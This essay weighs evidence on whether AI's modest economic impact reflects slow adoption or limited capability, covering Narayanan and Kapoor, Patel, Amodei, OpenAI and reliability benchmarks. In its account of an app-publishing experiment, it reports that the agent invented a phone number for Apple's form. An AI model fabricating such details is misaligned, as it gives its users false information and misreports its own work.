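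Other barriers depend partly on how good the technology is. A regulator that approves medical devices on evidence of safety can approve a better device without a change in the law. People learn to use a product faster when it is simpler, as ChatGPT became when it began choosing reasoning models automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed that change as a product improvement, which in their framework is different from an improvement in the model's capability. But a better model may make the simpler product possible.

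Elsewhere in the guide they make a more careful claim, that capability thresholds are "necessary but not always sufficient" for transformative effects. Reaching the threshold may be nearly enough for the surgery's emails, where no law or outside body stands in the way, but it clearly isn't enough for air traffic control.

### Cautious and aggressive adopters

Alexander and his co-authors think that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone's approval. Alexander and his co-authors cite one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They think AI spreads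 this way because it is general enough to fit into people's existing work, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such surveys mix serious uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing notes. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported using a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that the surveys probably asked different questions or reached very different doctors, so neither settles how much doctors use AI in medical decisions.

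The wider dispute about speed has the same problem. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% for May 2026. But the earlier study also estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The productivity figures are a quarter of the hours figures, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they used it. With a gain of that size, the economic effect depends mostly on how many hours people use AI, and the number of users is a poor measure of those hours.

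Whether to watch cautious or aggressive adopters depends on the question. Cotra observed that Narayanan was asking when AI would have spread through every kind of work, while she was asking where its first explosive effects would appear. The usefulness gap is closer to his question because it concerns ordinary work. If one firm in a hundred of equal size doubles its output and the others don't change, total output rises by only 1%.

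Firms that make AI are the exception. If one uses its own models to build better ones, all the other firms can buy the result. Alexander and his co-authors expect AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and they see few obstacles to adoption inside AI companies, which face little regulation and know the technology well. An AI company could then use and improve its models quickly while most other firms were still deciding whether to buy them. Narayanan predicts that the effect on everyone else will still be gradual. Better models wouldn't by themselves change laws or reorganise offices, but they would remove the barriers caused by errors.

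### What changed in 2026

The 2025 essay argued that a focus on benchmarks leads the AI community to consistently overestimate AI's real-world impact. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan also co-wrote, allows for errors in both directions. It points out that an agent capable of the work may still fail a benchmark task because of a limit on website requests or a test meant to keep out bots. Benchmarks also tend to have small budgets, because testers must repeat them hundreds of times. The researchers propose giving agents a few long, real tasks, helping them past incidental obstacles, and reading the full record of what they did.

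They began by asking an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote the app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

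The agent's work took about 0.3% of the total time, so a much faster agent would have saved almost no time. Of the roughly $1,000 cost, $975 went on checking whether Apple had replied. This fits the view that many barriers lie outside the model. However, the agent also handled the forms and certificates, the kind of slow, bureaucratic work that has resisted automation, so most of that paperwork was not an external barrier.

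One success shows that the agent can do the task but, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, doesn't measure its reliability. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the published app has a sound switch that does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues used scaffold software with known security risks, and they warn that those risks could hold back adoption even as models improve. Surveys would show this as slow adoption, even though the barrier comes from the technology.

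In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, examined Google's announcement that its agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the agents' logs. Even so, they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. In another post that month, they repeated their view of diffusion, that products, workflows and regulation stand between a new capability and its economic effects. They made an exception for misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything.

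### What would refute the framework?

A framework with a speed limit at every stage can explain almost any delay after the fact. An unreliable model can be attributed to slow innovation, and a reliable model that hardly anyone uses to slow diffusion. Rapid success in one field could mean that the limits there were weak. Alexander and his co-authors complain that they couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

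Part of the thesis really is close to a tautology, because AI can't help with work that nobody uses it for. The prediction that its economic effects will take decades is not, and neither is the claim that AI must learn through deployment. Narayanan told Cotra that such broad claims are testable, but that testing them takes a collection of indicators and some human judgement. He agreed that several observations would count against his view:

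- A system learns a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, purely or mostly in a lab.
- A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or wedding planning, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general personal assistant that people want to use, able to send emails and book flights without special preparation, appears in 2025 or 2026.
- AI companies' internal records show them rapidly handing broad decisions to AI, including control of significant sums of money.

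The app experiment resembles the expensive agent, but a single run can't establish reliability. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a limited version of the look inside AI companies that Cotra wanted. It tentatively credited AI with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This supports her view that AI companies can speed up their own research, but it doesn't show that they have handed over the broader decisions she described.

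The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question. The tie is consistent with the prediction, but if the bots kept improving at a similar rate, they would soon refute it. Even then, only the claim about AI's abilities would have failed, since organisations could still be slow to act on the forecasts.

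Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to repeatedly improve itself. They also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely than slightly wrong. But the limits could also fail one at a time, so that AI spreads quickly through customs paperwork and slowly through hospitals.

Researchers could test the framework by tracking all of Narayanan's measures together for a single kind of work. Suppose an agent's success rate on real customs declarations passes the level that most forwarders need, and no law stops them from using it. If most of them delegate the work to it within six months, their earlier caution was probably about reliability. If few have done so after five years, something else is holding them back. For the result to count for or against the framework, its supporters would have to say in advance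 how fast adoption would need to be to contradict it.

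## The dispute over whether slow diffusion is an excuse

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for AI's small economic effect. He called it "cope", slang for a comforting story that spares people a disappointing truth. He argued that, outside coding, the models "just lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value".

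### Patel's argument

Put in order, his reasoning is:

1. A firm would find it easier to take on a human-level AI than to hire a person.
2. Firms hire people all the time, although hiring is slow and risky.
3. Firms would therefore buy human-level AI quickly and spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
4. AI companies' revenue is about 10,000 times smaller than what knowledge workers earn.
5. So today's models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

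To support the first premise, Patel points out that an AI could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes and absorb what the firm's other AI workers had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm could run another copy of an AI it had already vetted.

Patel also borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. When people say that new technologies spread slowly, Byrnes asks how skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately, and says that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever those immigrants do. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and adds that such a system does not exist yet.

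Immigrants can't always start using their skills immediately. Many countries make foreign-trained doctors requalify, which can keep even skilled ones from practising for years. Immigrants also arrive in an economy that has had centuries to develop ways of employing people, such as contracts, references and courts. Firms have far fewer such arrangements for AI. A human-level AI could do most of the paperwork, but it couldn't grant itself a licence or decide who is liable for its mistakes.

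The revenue premise is out of date. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel expected Anthropic alone to end 2026 with about $100–150 billion of revenue. The world's $50 trillion wage bill would then be hundreds of times Anthropic's revenue, not 10,000 times.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI is worth to its users. If an agent did £30,000 of clerical work for £300, its developer's revenue would be 1% of the wages it replaced, and the customer would save the other £29,700. Patel himself expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, which tends to keep prices low.

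### Amodei's answer

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that the models' abilities are growing exponentially and fast, and that their diffusion through the economy is also fast and exponential but lags behind. Unlike "AI as Normal Technology", he expects AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, though not instantly.

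Amodei's example was Claude Code. A programmer can start using it straight away, but a large company has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Its leaders have to be convinced that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then someone has to plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. He said that individual programmers and young startups therefore adopt such products many months before a large food company does.

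This explanation suits Anthropic, because it implies that its product works and customers are slow to adopt it. But when Patel asked when AI would be able to do a video editor's job, Amodei said that deployment was also partly waiting for models to get better at operating a computer through its screen, a skill he thought "has to pass a point of reliability". By his recollection, scores on OSWorld, a benchmark for this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65 and 70% in fifteen months.

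Amodei also agreed that AGI had not arrived. He expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners, and said that it clearly didn't exist yet. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. Much of their dispute comes from talking about different systems.

| | The systems of early 2026 | A hypothetical human-level system |
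|---|---|---|
| Patel | Can't do most jobs, mainly because they don't learn on the job | Would spread very quickly |
| Amodei | Already valuable, but held back by both reliability and slow customers | Would bring in trillions of dollars after a delay of perhaps one or two years, at most five |

### What low use can show

Low use is evidence of low capability only if a capable system would have been adopted quickly. Rapid adoption is plausible for a human-level system but less so for one that is merely useful.

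Suppose, for illustration, that a human-level system has a 90% chance of spreading widely within a year, a useful one 30% and a poor one 5%. If a system hasn't spread widely after a year, someone who thought it equally likely to be human-level or poor should lower the chance that it is human-level from 50% to about 10%. Someone who thought it equally likely to be useful or poor should lower the chance that it is useful only to 42%.

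Patel therefore has good evidence that the models were not at human level, which Amodei didn't dispute, but much weaker evidence that people were already using most of the models' capabilities.

Revenue could also be low because there aren't enough computers. Data centres take a year or two to build, and Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. AI companies therefore have reason to order less computing capacity than their most hopeful forecasts would justify. A shortage of capacity might then limit sales of a human-level system that arrived early, even if it worked perfectly and every firm wanted it.

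Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power if it believed its own forecasts. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but unsure how soon customers would pay for it. Someone who believed in diffusion lag would be this cautious, but someone who privately doubted the technology would be too, so Anthropic's spending doesn't show whether Patel or Amodei is right.

### What delay can show

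Amodei's comparison between startups and large companies has a similar weakness. He said there was no reason for a programmer at a large company to adopt Claude Code more slowly than one at a startup. That is true only if Claude Code works equally well for both. A startup's code is usually new, while a food company may depend on decades-old programs that nobody fully understands. If the agent makes more mistakes on those programs, some of the delay is justified caution. The company could check this by testing the agent on past jobs before the legal review began.

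Amodei said that everything so far was compatible with his two exponentials. It is, but it is also compatible with customers who adopt on time and models that are worth less than they appear. Suppose the value that the models appear able to deliver grows as $Ke^{gt}$, and customers are a time $\tau$ behind. The value they get is

$$Ke^{g(t-\tau)} = e^{-g\tau} \times Ke^{gt}.$$

The left side describes models that are as good as they appear but that customers adopt late, while the right side describes models that customers adopt on time but that deliver only a fixed fraction, $e^{-g\tau}$, of their apparent value. Both produce the same curve. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. At that rate, a six-month lag produces the same curve as models that deliver 32% of their apparent value.

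If the models stopped improving, the effect on revenue would depend on which explanation was right. If customers were six months behind, they would keep catching up, and revenue would roughly triple before it levelled off. If the models had been overrated and customers were already up to date, revenue would level off at once.

### The same model in a chat window and in a coding agent

Revenue from a model also depends on the software around it. A programmer who uses a chat window has to copy code back and forth, while a coding agent can open the files, run the program and test its own changes. If nobody had built coding agents, the same models would have brought in far less revenue from programmers, and by Patel's argument we would have concluded that they couldn't program well. Revenue from other occupations may be low because nobody has built similar software for them yet.

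But software wasn't enough by itself. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, wrote in a passage that Willison reposted in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Programmers already had the agents before then, and he credited better models for the change. This is one expert's impression, and he said it came with caveats, but it fits a large interaction between the two, in which better models made the agent software much more useful and the software made the models much more useful than they were in a chat window.

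Patel pointed out in the interview that programming has another advantage. Existing code is a written record of much of what a new programmer would have to learn, and a model can read it. Few other jobs have such a record.

His own experience is better evidence for his view than the revenue figures. He has tried for years to use language models for tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The task involves only text, he wants the models to succeed, and he doesn't have to go through a large company's approval process. He says they do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and that he can't coach them to improve as he would a person, so he still hires people.

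To compare the model fairly with a new editor, Patel would have to put as much effort into teaching it as into training the editor, perhaps by writing down his preferences and collecting clips he liked and disliked. If the model then did a nine-out-of-ten job, someone could say he had been slow to prepare. Patel could reply that a good editor learns his taste without a manual, so needing one is a weakness of the model.

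He also describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel objected that training a model for every such small task in every laboratory would cost more than it was worth. Suppose a model cost £5,000 to train and saved the laboratory £2,000 before the laboratory changed how it prepared its slides. The biologist would be right to keep judging the dots herself, and although AI "can" do the task, her decision wouldn't leave a useful ability unused.

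### One failure rate, two conclusions

People on both sides have used the 95% figure from a July 2025 study by MIT's NANDA initiative. In a New York Times article, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that 95% of companies that ran AI pilots had found little or no return, and suggested that errors might be one reason AI had not brought the expected profits. Timothy Lee, in his newsletter Understanding AI, interpreted the figure as a sign that companies were early in learning to use a new technology.

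Lee also found that the 95% failure rate applied only to custom AI tools built for businesses. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40% of the time. If equal numbers of companies had tried each kind, about 78% would have failed.

Even the correct figure doesn't support either conclusion by itself, because a pilot can fail because the tool is bad or because the company is unprepared. Users told the MIT researchers that the custom tools were brittle, which is a complaint about reliability, and that they didn't suit the way people worked, which could be the fault of the tool or the company. The result also gives no support to Marcus's proposal that companies concentrate on specialised AI, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold. The tools with the 95% failure rate were the more specialised ones, though they were too different from AlphaFold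 to refute him.

A high adoption figure can also be misleading. Amodei told Patel that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people had misread his earlier prediction of this to mean that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, could be said to write all software. Amodei agreed that lines of code were a weak measure. He estimated that coding models made work 15 to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

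### An overhang that OpenAI assumes

"Capability overhang" has become the most influential name for the diffusion explanation. In January 2026 OpenAI defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* defines it more broadly, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Under the broader definition, the overhang could be large even if everyone used AI as much as possible. If AI passed its tests but often failed at real work, users would get little value from it, and the shortfall would count as unused ability.

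OpenAI's main figure, a sevenfold difference in computation between heavy and median ChatGPT users, has also changed in the retelling. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described it as "seven times the amount of intelligence" and compared frontier users with the average user instead of the median. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* goes further and concludes that heavy users can produce more economically valuable work as a result.

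The company's evidence for that conclusion includes a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 businesses, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits the features probably both use them more and save more time with them. As heise online notes, OpenAI's usage figures don't show an effect on productivity either.

OpenAI also gives examples of people who have used AI well, including a Dutch doctor with about 4,300 patients. She built customised versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients using national guidelines. She reviews and personalises each reply, and the system saves her an estimated third of her time. Her case shows that a committed user can get much more from a model than most people do. It doesn't show how many other doctors could do the same, since OpenAI chose the example and she built the tools herself.

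To show that an overhang exists, OpenAI would need to give the training or software it recommends to a random sample of typical users and check whether they did better work than similar users without it. Until then, its commercial interest in heavier use is a reason to be cautious about the claim.

### Reliability and progress

Critics of AI's reliability complain that people mistake their criticism for denying progress. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* says that anyone who doubts that AI will soon automate all knowledge work is treated as if they had claimed that "deep learning has hit a wall". Amodei has the opposite complaint, that some people use "diffusion" as a buzzword to suggest that AI is no big deal.

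Progress and unreliability are compatible, and some benchmarks now measure both. Arachne Mag lists several that report how often a model succeeds once and how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts. These scores are for models from before the GPT-6 generation:

| Benchmark | Model | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxBench (real tax questions) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 78% | 29% (five attempts) |
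| τ-bench Banking (customer support) | GPT-5.5 | 37% | 21% (four attempts) |

The tax result looks better than the banking result, but the tax errors may be harder to manage. If the model had a 78% chance of getting each tax question right, independently on each attempt, it would get all five attempts right $0.78^5$, or 29%, of the time. That matches its actual rate, so its errors seem to be spread across nearly all the questions. If it likewise had a 37% chance on each banking task, it would succeed four times in a row on only 2% of them. It did so on 21%, so it must be reliable on some tasks and poor on others. A bank could delegate the tasks the model does reliably if it could identify them, but a tax adviser would have to check every answer.

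Sceptics also draw conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. Arachne Mag cites Pan and colleagues' finding that most deployed agents run for at most ten steps as a sign that people don't trust them, but companies also limit steps to save time and money. It also cites a study of 100,000 programmers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff, in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. The argument is that programmers have already done much of the work of adopting AI, so slow adoption can't explain such a modest return. But someone still has to review the extra code and decide what is worth releasing, so the result doesn't show that the code was unreliable.

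### Remedies for the wrong cause

A wrong diagnosis can be expensive. Suppose the freight forwarder has 1,000 customs declarations to prepare, and its IT department won't let the AI agent do them. Overruling the department gains £70,000 if the agent gets 90% right, but loses £20,000 if it gets only 60% right. In the first case, waiting for a better model means forgoing the £70,000. The managers can't choose sensibly until they know the success rate.

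Public advice often skips this step. OpenAI offers governments training courses, certificates and help with bringing AI into schools and public services. These programmes should help when a tool is reliable but people don't know what it can do. When the tool is unreliable, they may teach more people to delegate work that it gets wrong, unless they also cover when not to use it.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, blames IT governance and risk-averse procedures for keeping AI from doing its best work, according to Microsoft's summary of his article in The Economist. Microsoft agrees that organisations cause the gap but warns against dismantling the controls that AI adoption depends on. It recommends building more infrastructure, including identity checks, permissions, connections to company data and records of what agents have done. Microsoft sells such products, so its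 advice deserves the same caution as OpenAI's.

Microsoft also observes that today's AI approaches every task like a new employee on their first day. Patel's complaint about choosing clips is very similar, but Microsoft's remedy is for companies to write "skills", sets of directions for doing a particular piece of work their way. Patel thinks the models need a new ability to learn from experience, which may take another five to ten years to reach human level. A company that waits for that ability will waste years if written directions are enough for the job. But Patel says most jobs change from day to day, and a company may never finish writing directions for those.

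Microsoft suggests that a company find out which remedy it needs by picking one recurring piece of work and asking where people step in just to move it along. The company should also count how often people step in to correct the AI. If 80 of 100 interventions are to supply a missing password or approval, better infrastructure would remove most of them, but if 80 are to correct mistakes, better permissions would only let the agent make those mistakes faster.
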